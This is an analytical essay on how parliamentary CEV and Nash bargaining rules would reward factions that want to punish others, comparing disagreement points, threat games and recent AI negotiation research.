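Cederborg states his general claim most plainly in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a follow-up from January 2025. His example is Bill, who believes that everyone else deserves to suffer. The more harm Bill wants the AI to do to them, the larger the concession he can ask for in return for his vote. The group with the greatest advantage in the parliament is therefore whichever one wants to hurt everyone else as much as possible.

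The formula supports this as a claim about what Bill can ask for, since p × (1 + H) grows with H. But H measures how bad the others find the harm, not how much Bill wants it, and he must also be willing to trade. Cederborg himself describes fanatics with a sacred rule against compromise, and notes that parliamentary CEV would normally give them no direct influence. They won't trade their votes, and if the lottery is only a pretence, they have too few votes to win.

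### Rarer fanatics and smaller harms

People often respond that there are too few fanatics to matter. One commenter on Cederborg's post made this point and added, without much confidence in either, that minds designed for happiness might be able to enjoy about as much as they can suffer, unlike minds shaped by evolution. Both factors would reduce the fanatics' influence, and the formula gives the size of the reduction. This illustration assumes that everyone else agrees on the best future, which is worth +1 to them.

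| Worth of the hell to the others | Most they would give up if 1 in 100 wants it | If 1 in 1,000 wants it | If 1 in a million wants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.0002% |
| −10 | 11% | 1.1% | 0.0011% |
| −100 | everything | 10.1% | 0.01% |
| −1,000 | everything | everything | 0.1% |
| −1,000,000 | everything | everything | everything |

When hell is only as bad as heaven is good, the punitive one gets exactly the 2% he would settle for, which leaves nothing to bargain over. If one person in a million wants a hell worth −100, the others would hardly notice what they gave up to buy that person off. With very few fanatics, the argument works only if the hell is correspondingly worse. People who believe a superintelligence could always invent something worse will expect the bottom row of the table, while those who believe there is a limit to how bad anything can be for a person will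 expect one of the other rows. With more fanatics, the hell need not be as bad. If 10% of people had such wishes, a hell nine times as bad as heaven is good would make an empty future as good as the lottery.

Another reply is that the numbers are too extreme to show much about realistic cases. The reviewer of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* who suggested an example with cake and spanking thought some readers had got stuck on the 10^15 years of torture. The example has five people, one of them a sadist. Suppose the winner of the lottery takes the whole cake, and the sadist, if he wins, also spanks the other four. As with Ann and Ben, spanking is worth 0.2 of a cake to the sadist and is as bad for each victim as losing 0.6 of a cake.

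The lottery is worth 0.24 of a cake to the sadist, who has a one-in-five chance of an outcome he values at 1.2 cakes. It is worth 0.08 to each of the others, who have a one-in-five chance of a cake and a one-in-five chance of a spanking. That adds up to 0.56 of a cake, so the five of them gain 0.44 if they share the cake and nobody spanks anyone. If they divide this gain equally, the sadist gets about 0.33 of the cake and the others about 0.17 each. Nobody is hurt, but the sadist gets almost twice as much cake as any of the others because he wants to spank them. Without that desire, everyone would have had 0.2.

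### Would extrapolation dissolve the wish?

Cederborg assumes that some people would still want heretics punished after they had learned everything and thought it over. A defender of CEV can deny this. In one example from Arbital, a long talk about how revenge affects civilisations over time could change the mind of a person who wants revenge on the Capulet family. In another, a person campaigns against green shoes, supposedly out of goodness, and gives up the campaign after seeing a printout of his emotions that shows a lot of bitterness towards people who wear them.

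Yudkowsky described a harder case in 2004. Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts other people. An AI that could look inside Fred's mind would find that his real reason is that he hates Steve. It would also find that Fred thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill, that he hopes to outgrow his hatred, and that he would be horrified by his plan if he did. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, even though Fred has decided to do it.

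Fred's hatred disappears because Fred has a standard of his own that condemns it. The would-be avenger is open to an argument about consequences, and the campaigner would be ashamed of his bitterness. A fanatic who believes that heretics deserve hell, and is glad to believe it, may have nothing comparable. Yudkowsky's paper also contains a rule that a person's volition should count only the desires that the person wants it to count, which would exclude Fred's hatred but keep the fanatic's. New information would change the fanatic's mind if his wish rests on a factual mistake, for example about what God commands, but it is less likely to change the mind of someone who believes in desert itself. Michael Moore and other retributivists know the arguments against retribution well and still believe in it, although the punishments they defend are proportionate.

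Yudkowsky also replied to people who fear that everyone else is rotten. Someone who is disgusted by a horrible future they imagine is using a human ability to judge futures, and extrapolation uses the same ability. This is a good reason to hope that most people's extrapolated wishes would be decent. But it is not enough for a parliament with a lottery, where even a tiny remainder of bad wishes can do a lot of harm. Yudkowsky wrote that extrapolating volition "seeks out the light in human nature", but added that he was not sure even of this.

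Extrapolation might even create punitive wishes. Cederborg imagines a man named Gregg whose strongest desire is to become a true believer who never compromises with heretics. If the AI extrapolates Gregg into the person he wishes to be, the result is a purer fanatic than the real Gregg. Cederborg also compares two animal-rights activists, Todd and Jeff. Todd opposes all suffering. Jeff says he does too, but he assumes that everyone would protect animals if they knew the facts. When he learns that many people would still eat meat even if fully informed, he decides that they are bad and deserve punishment. In ordinary politics, nobody can tell the two men apart. In the parliament, the activists that Arbital's entry was meant to protect would depend on people like Todd, but people like Jeff would have far more influence.

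Extrapolation also gives the victims' delegates more knowledge. In Cederborg's thought experiment, the extrapolated delegates who compare the two punishments can understand horrors that the living heretics can't. Suppose that extrapolation removes the punitive wishes of 99 out of every 100 punitive people, so that their share falls from 1% to 0.01%. With a hell worth −100, the others would now give up at most about 1% of all resources. But if their delegates have also learned of a hell worth −10,000, they would again give up everything. Extrapolation therefore helps only to the extent that it removes punitive wishes faster than it gives everyone else more to fear.

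It is unclear how many such wishes would survive extrapolation. One writer on LessWrong suggested that the belief that heretics deserve eternal torture may come largely from competition for status rather than from what people really value, but did not want to rely on this. Cederborg replied that people have also written at length in private diaries about whether they themselves deserved hell, apparently taking for granted that heretics did. He conceded that the diarists may have expected others to read their diaries, and that an extrapolated diarist might find the idea of hell abhorrent. Another commenter guessed that no human being's extrapolated volition would include eternal torture. No experiment can check this guess, and a designer who relied on it would need it to be true of almost everybody.

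### Who still wants the lottery

Yudkowsky no longer supports starting from a random dictator. In a note on Arbital, he writes that the problem is more than sufficient reason not to. He adds that anyone who can't reliably notice such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that people of ordinary human intelligence probably shouldn't try it anyway.

Cederborg's note came seven years after the Arbital entry. In *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, from September 2024, he argues that there was no particular reason to expect anyone to find the problem. He wants researchers to study what would happen if builders succeeded in giving an AI the goals they chose, since better engineering can't help if those goals are bad.

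In LessWrong's review of posts from 2023, the reviewer who suggested the cake had already distrusted proposals like CEV and valued the post for finding one specific fault. The reviewer doubted that a real superintelligence's final goals would be nearly as clean and easy to analyse as parliamentary CEV. That is probably true, and it limits what we can predict from the thought experiment. It does less to defend the lottery, since a messier goal could still contain some rule for settling disagreements, and that rule would be harder to inspect. The reviewer also noted that the first goals an AI receives might persist even if people later tried to change them, which makes it more important to get them right.

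A reader of Cederborg's 2025 post agreed that people should analyse goals before using them, but expected developers to build the first very capable AIs to follow instructions, because that is easier than giving them humanity's values. Cederborg replied that someone may eventually build an AI that pursues such values on its own. Another reader thought powerful governments would never accept parliamentary CEV, since they would compare any deal with what they could get by force. Cederborg agreed that it was probably politically impossible, because it rewards people for wanting to hurt others and this is now publicly known.

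The main remaining reason to keep the lottery is that it protects minorities from a narrow majority, as Cederborg accepts in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. He also discusses a proposal that keeps the lottery but lets delegates vote only for Pareto improvements, a restriction he thinks would rule out every action. He would rather change which wishes count, so that the AI ignores hostile wishes about a person unless that person agrees to include them. The commenters who expect fanatics to be rare, or to change their minds, argue that the lottery would do little damage, which is a weaker claim than that it's the right starting point. Yudkowsky's note rejects the lottery without proposing another disagreement point.

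## Nash bargaining from a fixed disagreement point

The parliament does not determine how much a feared minority gets. In the example of the hundred people, the punitive one would accept as little as 2% of all resources, the others would give up to everything, and the rules allow any deal in between. Nash's bargaining theory selects a single deal, but only once someone has chosen the disagreement point.

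### Nash's four conditions

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash asked what conditions a reasonable bargain should meet. He took as given how much each party values every possible outcome and what happens without a deal. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists his four conditions, which in plain words are:

1. No available outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody (Pareto optimality).
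2. Parties in interchangeable positions gain equally (symmetry).
3. Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference, as long as the disagreement point stays the same (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
4. Changing the zero point or the unit of one party's utilities makes no difference (invariance to affine transformations).

Only one rule meets all four. Among the outcomes that leave nobody worse off than the disagreement point, it selects the one with the largest *Nash product*, the product of everyone's gains over that point.

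Suppose Ann still values cake by the amount she eats, but Ben values his share at its square root, so that a quarter of a cake is worth half as much to him as a whole one. If the cake spoils without a deal and Ann's share is x, the Nash product is x√(1 − x), which is largest when Ann gets two-thirds. Ben gets less than half because he is averse to risk, and would prefer a certain third of the cake to a coin toss for all of it.

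*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) compares Nash's rule with two others. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained, and the egalitarian solution makes the smallest gain as large as possible. Both give Ann about 62% of the cake. If two parties take turns making offers, their split approaches Nash's as they become more patient.

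Maximising the product of the parties' gains is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of those gains. The logarithm falls without limit as a gain shrinks towards zero, so Nash's rule never leaves a party with nothing if it could give every party something. A small gain also counts for a lot when it goes to a party that has gained very little.

The fourth condition stops a faction from getting more by caring a million times as much. Newberry and Ord wanted the same protection from their parliament. None of the four conditions depends on what anyone's wishes are about.

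### From moral theories to whole populations

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat moral theories as the bargaining parties. They raise each theory's gain to the power of the person's credence in it, then multiply the results. Since x^0.1 × x^0.2 = x^0.3, two identical theories with credences of 10% and 20% count as much as one theory with 30%. For a population, the natural equivalent is to give every person the same exponent.

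They tentatively conclude that Nash's rule is worse than a version of the rival approach, which adds up the theories' scores. One reason is that the rule can give different answers depending on whether choices are bargained over separately or together. In their example, Jenny is split evenly between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give a budget to preventing human extinction or to local homeless people. The budget matters most under utilitarianism, and the killing matters most under common-sense morality. If Jenny treats the two choices as separate bargains, Nash's rule has her toss a coin for each. If she treats them as one, it tends to pick letting two die and preventing extinction, which each theory ranks almost as highly as its favourite combination.

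Something similar happens if the hundred people in the example bargain only over how much of the future should be a hell, with the rest going to the best future, and a lottery among them decides if they fail to agree. The others have nothing to offer the punitive person for giving up his chance, so the result is the equivalent of the lottery, a hell on 1% of resources. They could offer him something else only if the bargain covered all uses of resources. Greaves notes in the slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* that, in general, if there are only two basic options and the disagreement point is a lottery weighted by credence, Nash's rule always returns the disagreement point.

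Nash's rule also treats dividing resources and gambling with them as equivalent. A donor torn between two charities might like the rule because it recommends splitting her money, but it rates tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to the winner just as highly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that most people who want to split their donations would accept this. For the hundred people, the rule treats the certainty of hell on 1% of resources as equivalent to a 1% chance of hell everywhere.

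The slides also mention that if one party values all outcomes equally, its gain is always zero, so the Nash product is zero for every possible future and the rule can't rank them. This is easy to fix. Anyone applying the rule to billions of people would have to leave out those who are indifferent to every outcome, which presumably wouldn't harm them by their own values.

The case for giving everyone's values some influence over powerful AI doesn't depend on Nash's rule. John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, argues that if everyone has a say, every moral theory gets a seat in a real-life moral parliament, so a mistaken theory is less likely to take control of everything. He adds that some uses of resources may be astronomically more valuable than others, and giving every theory a share makes it likely that at least some resources go to them. But if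 some uses are astronomically bad, giving every theory a share also makes it likely that some resources go to those. In the example, each of the 99 loses slightly more value from a hell on 1% of resources than the whole best future is worth.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, tylermjohn called for a bargain solver, which would be one way to give everyone a say. In the discussion, someone who had helped build Nash bargaining into a moral-parliament tool reported that the results depended heavily on the default, or disagreement point, and that with plausible defaults there was often no bargain to be made. They gave an example with two worldviews, one that cares about suffering everywhere and one that cares only about its own surroundings.

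| | Gains over the present course (first, second) | Product | Gains over the worst possible outcome (first, second) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2, 10 | 20 | 10,002, 12 | 120,024 |
| Option B | 4, 6 | 24 | 10,004, 8 | 80,032 |

Nash's rule picks B when the default is the present course, but A when the default is the worst possible outcome. In the second case, the first worldview gains 10,000 just by avoiding disaster, so its extra gain of 2 from B is tiny by comparison. The worldview that would be harmed more by the default therefore loses influence over everything else.

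### The hundred people with a lottery as the default

Suppose that the hundred people bargain as individuals, and that the disagreement point is the random-dictator baseline. It is worth −0.01 to each of the 99 and 0.01 to the punitive one. Let x be the share of resources that goes to his harmless control, with the rest going to the best future. Each of the 99 then gains 1 − x + 0.01, and he gains 0.5x − 0.01. The Nash product is

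(1.01 − x)^99 × (0.5x − 0.01).

The Nash product is largest when 1.01 − x = 99 × (x − 0.02), which gives x = 0.0299, or about 3.0% of all resources. The solution contains no hell, because the others give up far less by satisfying him with harmless control.

His share is the 2% he needs to be as well off as with the lottery, plus a hundredth of the gap between that and the most the others would give up. They would give up at most 101%, so the gap is 99%. He gets a hundredth of it because he is one of a hundred parties.

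If he had no wish to hurt anyone, his chance in the lottery would be worth a guaranteed 1% of resources to him, and he would get 1%. His leverage is therefore about 2% of all resources, which is close to the bottom of the range that the parliament's rules allow and far less than the whole future that Yudkowsky feared.

His leverage depends on how bad the others think the hell is. If they value it at −H, where the best future is worth 1, his share is 2% + (H − 1)/10,000, up to 100%. A hell worth −1,000 gives him about 12%, and he gets everything once the hell is about 9,800 times as bad as the best future is good. Without a rule to select the deal, his largest possible share reached 100% when the hell was 99 times as bad.

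The hundred people don't choose a hell, so by Nash's third condition, forbidding one in the agreement changes nothing as long as the lottery remains the default. The punitive person still gets 3.0%, but he gets only 1% if the hell is removed from the lottery. The leverage comes from the disagreement point, so forbidding the AI to carry out cruel agreements doesn't remove it if the disagreement point still includes a chance of the cruelty.

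### Individuals and blocs

Sending a single negotiator hurts the 99, even though they all want the same thing. With equal weights for the two sides, the Nash product becomes (1.01 − x)(0.5x − 0.01), which is largest at x = 0.515, so the punitive person gets 51.5% of all resources. He still needs 2% to match the lottery, and the 99 would gain nothing over the lottery if x reached 101%. He now gets half of the gap between those two figures instead of a hundredth.

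Weighting the exponents by the number of people on each side prevents this. If the 99 have a joint weight of 0.99 and the punitive one has 0.01, the result is 3.0% again. It stays the same for a population of any size if 1% of it is punitive and agrees on what it wants. Blocs become dangerous when a procedure gives equal weight to parties that represent very different numbers of people, such as countries, religions or worldviews with one vote each.

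The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the one punitive person about 51% even when all hundred people bargain separately. Each party gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained, and adding more people who share the 99's aims doesn't change that fraction. A harmless eccentric would get half of everything under this rule if the default were an empty future. Nash's rule is much better for a majority with shared aims, as long as the procedure counts its members as separate bargainers.

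### An empty future as the default

If failure to agree leads to an empty future, worth 0 to everyone, the Nash product is (1 − x)^99 × 0.5x, where x is the punitive person's share of resources. It is largest at x = 0.01, so he gets 1%. He would get the same share without his punitive wish, and the severity of the hell he wants doesn't affect it, because that hell won't happen if talks fail. If the two sides bargain as equally weighted blocs, he gets 50%, but so would anyone else in his position. His punitive wish gives him no leverage in either case.

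This works because he accepts resources as a substitute for harm. If he valued only the others' suffering and had no use for harmless control, the 99 would have nothing else to offer him. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* shows how two agents dividing a single good can both gain by discovering that they care about different aspects of it. In the extreme case, each goes from half of what it wants to all of it. The victims of a faction that wants only harm can't gain this way, because the faction wants the opposite of what they want.

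With the lottery as the default, nobody gains from the bargain, and the result is a hell on 1% of resources. With an empty future as the default, the Nash product is (1 − 101h)^99 × h, where h is the share of resources used for hell. This is largest at h = 1/10,100, or about 0.01%. Each of the other 99 people ends up with 0.99 instead of 1, the same loss as if they had given the punitive person 1% of resources to use harmlessly.

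The worse the others consider the hell, the fewer resources it gets. If they value it at −1,000,000 instead of −100, it gets about one part in a hundred million of all resources, and each of them still ends up with 0.99. With an empty future as the default, a punitive faction can therefore reduce what the others get by at most its share of the bargaining weight, however cruel it is. If the faction and its victims bargain as two equal blocs, the hell gets about 0.5% of resources and the victims end up with half of what they could have had.

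But the share of resources spent on hell never shrinks to zero. Without any hell, the punitive bargainer would gain nothing, so his factor in the Nash product would be zero and even the best future would score no higher than an empty one. People who think nobody should suffer merely because somebody else would like it will find even 0.01% too much, particularly if the resources include whole galaxies. They object to the rule giving everybody's wishes a claim to be partly satisfied, not to the arithmetic.

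### Victims without a seat

The hell stays small only because its victims take part in the bargaining. Suppose the punitive bargainer instead wants to hurt beings who have no seat, such as animals, artificial minds or people not yet born, and none of the other 99 care about them. The 99 then lose only the resources the hell uses. If h is the hell's share of resources, the Nash product is (1 − h)^99 × h, which is largest when h is 1%, about a hundred times its share in the earlier case. The lottery also gives 1%.

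The bargain also no longer steers him towards harmless uses. In the original example, he valued a hell twice as much as harmless control of the same resources, and the others made concessions to him in return for choosing control. When the victims have no seat, the others lose the same amount from either use, so Nash's rule gives him the one he prefers.

Outsiders can be partly protected without taking part in the bargain if someone who does take part cares about them. If all 99 of the other bargainers mind the outsiders' suffering as much as their own, the hell shrinks back to 0.01%. If only one of them does, and the punitive bargainer values only harm, the hell gets about 0.38%. That one sympathetic person has a hundredth of the bargaining weight but removes more than half of the hell, because Nash's rule gives great weight to anyone whose own gains are close to disappearing, and a large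 enough hell would leave that person with no gain at all.

### Choosing a default

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt considered the worst outcome for each party, a random dictator, and doing nothing as defaults for moral theories. A designer working with a whole population might add an equal share of resources for everyone, the present state of the world, or the world as it would be without the AI.

This table gives the results when the hundred people bargain as individuals. Ninety-nine of them have the same values as before. The hundredth either wants a hell but also values resources, values only harm, or wants an empty future and minds any other future in proportion to the resources it uses. The row for the present world assumes that the present world is worth 0.01 to each of the 99, 0 to either punitive person, and −0.01 to the person who wants an empty future.

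| Default | Harmless control by the first | Hell for the second | Left empty for the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | 3.0% | 1% | 1% |
| Equal shares, used as each person likes | 3.0% | 1% | 1% |
| Worst outcome for each | everything | 1% | everything |
| Empty future | 1% | 0.01% | everything |
| Present world | 1% | 0.01% | 99% |

The worst-outcome default gives the whole future to the first punitive person, and leaves all of it empty if the hundredth person wants that instead. The others start from −100 and would gain 100 by reaching an empty future, so they have little reason to hold out for the 1 more they could gain beyond that. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring any option that is worse than some other option by everyone's values. In their example, a donor who is unsure between two moral theories receives an application to inject rats with random chemicals. One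 theory finds it appalling and neither ranks it first, so they don't want its presence to influence the choice among the serious applications. This refinement removes horrors that nobody wants, so if the hundredth person wants an empty future, it would cut the empty share back to 1%. It doesn't remove the hell when the hundredth person is punitive, because that person prefers the hell to everything else.

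They also show that a theory with only 1% credence can get its favourite option outright when the default is far worse than either option for the other theory but not much worse for the 1% theory. By their condition, the person who values only harm gets a future that is entirely hell if the default is worth less than about −10,100 to each of the other 99 people and is no worse for him than an empty future. A well-meaning designer might pick such a default, reasoning that any agreement is better than an unlimited catastrophe.

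An empty-future default protects the 99 from both punitive people but lets the third person block every future with people in it. That person considers any such future worse than no deal, so Nash's rule permits none. They don't have to threaten anybody, and the others have nothing to offer them. The forum participant who described the two worldviews made the same point about anti-natalists, who think it is wrong to bring people into existence. One answer is to exclude obstinate minorities, but then the bargain no longer includes everyone. Another is to drop the requirement that everyone do at least as well as under the default, but then some people have no reason of their own to take part.

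Using the present world as the default favours whoever is already content with it. If the first punitive person valued the present world as much as harmless control of 10% of resources, perhaps because he runs a government that persecutes heretics, the bargain would give him about 11%. The person who wants an empty future would also keep the world at its present size forever. A default of "no AI" raises the same problems. People will also disagree about what would happen without the AI, and a party might deliberately make that outcome worse to improve its position.

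Equal shares are attractive because everyone starts with the same amount. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) defends something similar for one person's moral uncertainty. Each theory has an imagined representative, who controls a share of the person's resources that matches the person's credence in the theory. In one example, Jane is torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism. Her utilitarian representative would spend its half on a fertility programme and her anti-natalist representative would spend its half on contraception, and the two would cancel out. Both would prefer her to give everything to malaria nets, so they can strike a bargain. According to the forum participant, people using the tool usually found no such bargain, since most worldviews have a project that suits them perfectly and are best served by spending their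 own share on it.

A punitive faction's share always interferes with other people's aims, so there is always a bargain to make in which the others give something up. That's why equal shares are no better than the lottery. A default in which nobody may use their share against others would cut the first punitive person back to 1%, but someone would have to decide in advance which uses count as harm.

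### What people choose as a compromise

Some evidence suggests that ordinary people find Nash's rule fair. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked adults in the United States to imagine that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three equally sized groups, and to choose the "best compromise". The proposals reduced waiting times, travel times or the cost of a medical visit, or added years of life.

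In one scenario, the first proposal cut the cost of a visit by 1 dollar for one group and by 101 dollars for each of the other two, while the second cut it by 51 dollars for all three groups. The first proposal has the larger sum of benefits (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201). Choosing by sum and choosing by product led to different proposals in 162 (0.8%) of the 19,657 possible scenarios with benefits of 1, 51 or 101. When the benefits could be any whole number from 1 to 101, the two methods disagreed about 17% of the time.

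For the main test, the researchers used 18 scenarios where the methods disagreed. They put each one in four contexts and showed each version to three people, which gave 216 answers per condition.

| What participants saw | Chose the Nash option | Chose the option with the largest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 116 of 216 | 37 of 216 |
| Area chart | 165 of 216 | 26 of 216 |
| Volume chart | 145 of 216 | 38 of 216 |
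| Both charts | 158 of 216 | 24 of 216 |

Random guessing would have given 72. The area chart was designed to make the sum easy to see, and participants who saw it chose the Nash option most often. The evidence is weaker for participants who saw only numbers. When the two methods agreed on the best proposal, participants picked it in only 56 of 132 cases, so many were probably struggling with the task. In the scenarios where the methods disagreed, GPT-4 favoured the Nash option even more strongly than people did. But where the methods agreed, GPT-4 usually did no better than chance on the simpler set of scenarios.

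The experiment doesn't test whether people accept what Nash's rule gives to hostile factions, because every proposal helped every group and no group wanted to hurt another. Moore and colleagues set the disagreement point at 1, the smallest benefit any group could receive, so no group stood to lose from failing to agree. From that point, Nash's rule favors the equal proposal. But suppose that without a deal, every group's visits would cost 1,000 dollars more. The gains are then 1,001, 1,101 and 1,101 under the unequal proposal and 1,051 for each group under the equal one, so the unequal proposal has the larger product and Nash's rule favors it instead. The participants probably liked the equal proposal because it was equal.

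### AI systems that simulate negotiation

Some recent work on AI also relies on imagined or simulated bargains. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that an AI should try to do what the affected people would agree to, using shortcuts when working out the full agreement would take too many resources. One method is for a language model to simulate the negotiation. The paper's prompt instructs the model to list everyone involved and the possible actions, imagine the stakeholders negotiating as rational actors who seek mutual benefit, and consider what each person would consent to if actually consulted.

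Levine and colleagues define a contract as an agreement, free from deception, manipulation and coercion, that makes each person better off than their best outside option. This comes close to fixing a disagreement point, but they leave open how much of the definition a simulation should include. A simple version, they say, might just maximise total benefit, while a complex one might model people's outside options. The ban on coercion would clearly exclude someone who threatens harm to get concessions. It is less clear whether it covers a fanatic who would harm heretics anyway and would rather not negotiate.

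Their test cases are mostly of a different kind. In the difficult ones, following a rule such as "don't interfere with other people's property" conflicts with what the owner would probably agree to if asked. Nobody in these cases wants the owner to suffer. If someone did, the instruction to list everyone involved would matter a great deal, because any victim the model left out would not be represented in the bargaining.

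*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) trains a model by having it negotiate with a copy of itself. The two copies had opposed personas, such as one that wants to cut costs and one that wants the highest quality, and up to seven turns to agree on a plan. Training used 1,100 invented dilemmas and 25 pairs of personas. A second language model judged whether the copies had agreed and scored the plan from 0 to 5 on knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Failed talks scored 0. Training made the model substantially better at resolving conflicts, and it scored about as well on the researchers' measure of alignment as a model trained without negotiation.

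A score of 0 works a little like an empty-future default, since neither persona has a private fallback and a punitive persona would have no lottery to hope for if the talks failed. But the zero also teaches the model that almost any agreement is better than none, so the model might concede too much to a partner that refused to budge. Whether it learned to agree to suffering as a concession would depend on how the judge scored the plan. Anantaprayoon and colleagues include benevolence in the score, so in their system the judge's assessment of the outcome would have to serve the purpose that the disagreement point serves in Nash's theory.

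*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) takes the Nash solution as the target for AI negotiators and gives each party a disagreement point. It criticises the usual practice of training models on human negotiations, because people often settle for deals that leave much of the possible gain unused. On one standard set of negotiation dialogues, widely used models captured almost none of the joint gain. Better methods would bring a negotiator closer to the Nash solution for whatever disagreement points it is given, even if a faction gets to run its hell in one of them.

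## Nash bargaining when parties can threaten

Fixing the no-deal outcome in advance, for example as an empty future, stops a punitive faction from gaining leverage through its cruelty, but somebody has to impose that outcome on everyone. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash instead let the parties determine the no-deal outcome by threatening each other, which is closer to what happens between people who can hurt one another.

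### The threat game

Each party first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, without knowing the other's choice. The outcome of carrying out both threats becomes the disagreement point, and the parties divide the gains over that point by Nash's earlier rule. As under that rule, the solution depends only on how much each party likes or dislikes each possible outcome.

The arithmetic is simple if the parties can pass each other something they value equally, such as money. Economists call this *transferable utility*. Suppose that Ann and Ben have 10 units to share, and that failed talks would leave Ann with a and Ben with b. If Ann gets x, the Nash product is (x − a)(10 − x − b). The two factors always add up to 10 − a − b, so their product is largest when Ann and Ben gain equally, as they did with the cake. This gives

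x = 5 + (a − b)/2.

Ann gets half the total plus half the difference between her threat payoff and Ben's, and Ben gets the rest. Suppose Ann can harm Ben by 10 and he can't harm her.

| Ann's position | If talks fail (Ann, Ben) | Ann's share | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| She makes no threat | 0, 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Harming Ben would cost her 1 | −1, −10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| She would enjoy harming Ben, at +2 | 2, −10 | 11 | −1 |

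In the last case, Ben hands over all ten units and one more from his savings. Each is 9 better off than if the talks had failed. If Ben had no savings, Ann would get 10.

As in the cake example, most of Ann's gain comes from Ben's fear. Carrying out the threat would leave her 1 worse off, but making it raises her share by 4.5, and enjoying the harm adds another 1.5. Enjoyment also makes the threat more credible, as in the spanking example.

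Ann gains by threatening Ben whenever carrying out the threat would hurt him more than her. Even if she would lose 9 by harming him by 10, the threat would get her 5.5. Her best threat is the one that maximises her payoff minus his if talks fail, so even if she wishes Ben no harm, she chooses it as if his losses were her gains. If Ben can also threaten, and each can harm the other by 10 while losing 1, both do better by threatening, whatever the other does. They still split the ten units equally, but failed talks would now leave each of them 11 worse off.

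The agreed deal includes the harm if Ann enjoys it more than Ben minds it. If the harm is worth 12 to her, Ben can't offer her enough to give it up. In the solution, she harms him and they split the ten units equally, leaving Ann with 17 and Ben with −5.

### Who would hold Ann to her threat?

If harming Ben would lower Ann's own utility by 1, her threat to do so is strategic, and Nash's solution needs something that binds her to carrying it out. *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game* (Houba and Bolt 1997) analyses a version without commitment and gets different results from the standard ones. Houba and Bolt could recover the standard results only by adding assumptions, which they concluded were already implicit in the standard analysis.

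Abreu and Pearce argue in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcement is much less of a problem in a game with no end, where the parties can sign contracts, than in Nash's one-off game. A single bargain in which an AI settles the whole future is much more like the one-off game, because nobody would have a reputation to protect for a next round.

The AI would also have to decide what would happen if the hypothetical talks broke down. It could predict what each person would really do. Ann would then get 5 if she finds the harm costly and 11 if she enjoys it, so her leverage would be 6 units. If threats are binding, she gets 9.5 even without the wish to harm, so her leverage is only 1.5. Binding threats reduce the advantage of cruelty only because they let everyone else extort too.

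### Threats nobody made

Neither method requires Ann to say anything. Even if she has never told anyone that she would enjoy hurting Ben or asked him for units, an AI that predicts what she would do after failed talks gives her 11 units. It does so because it accounts for her wish to hurt him and his fear of being hurt.

An AI that followed Nash's theory exactly would go further, working out the best threat for each person and treating it as binding. Even if Ann would give up 9 units to avoid hurting Ben, she would still gain half a unit from a threat she had never thought of. The threat would leave her worse off only if she minded the harm more than Ben did. Only the AI could hold her to it, so the AI would have to be prepared to do the harm, or to make her do it, against both people's wishes.

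The same thing can happen among the hundred people. Suppose each of them controls 1% of all resources if talks fail, and the AI assumes that people can commit in advance to how they will use their share. The hundredth person either wants a hell for the others, as before, or wants only harmless control and doesn't care what happens to anyone else.

| Worth of the hell to each of the 99 | Share if he wants the hell | Share if he doesn't and makes no threat | Share if he doesn't but binds himself to it |
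|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 3.0% | 1% | 1.01% |
| −1,000 | 12.0% | 1% | 10.0% |
| −10,000 | everything | 1% | everything |

The harmless person has to give up his own 1% in the no-deal outcome to make the threat, so it raises his share only if the hell is more than 99 times as bad as the best future is good. With a bad enough hell, he gets nearly as much as the fanatic. If the AI can think of such a hell and assigns everyone their best threat, the calculation treats everyone who doesn't share the majority's aims as an extortioner, and people's actual wishes to punish hardly matter.

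Larger groups can also threaten as blocs. Ray and Vohra (2024) propose a version of Nash's rule in which a deal must give each coalition at least what it could get alone, but the gains are not divided starting from that threat. Suppose three people share 12 units, and two of them could break away and harm the third, who would get −10 while the pair would enjoy it and get +2 each. If these payoffs are the disagreement point, the pair get 8 each and the victim gets −4. If the threat is only a constraint, the pair must get at least 2 each, and an equal split already gives them 4, so the threat changes nothing. But the rule still subtracts each individual's own disagreement payoff, so it would not reduce a single fanatic's leverage.

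### When spite leads to conflict

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines an agent as *spiteful* if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. This includes a wish to harm others in general or those who have done wrong, and hatred of a particular group.

The Center thinks that few people unconditionally want to impose large costs on others, but that the wish to punish perceived wrongdoers is ubiquitous. It quotes a review of research on revenge, which suggests that people mostly don't have deterrence in mind. They care more about whether a punishment matches the wrong than about whether it prevents future harm, and in economic games they take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. If this is right, many human threats of punishment are sincere.

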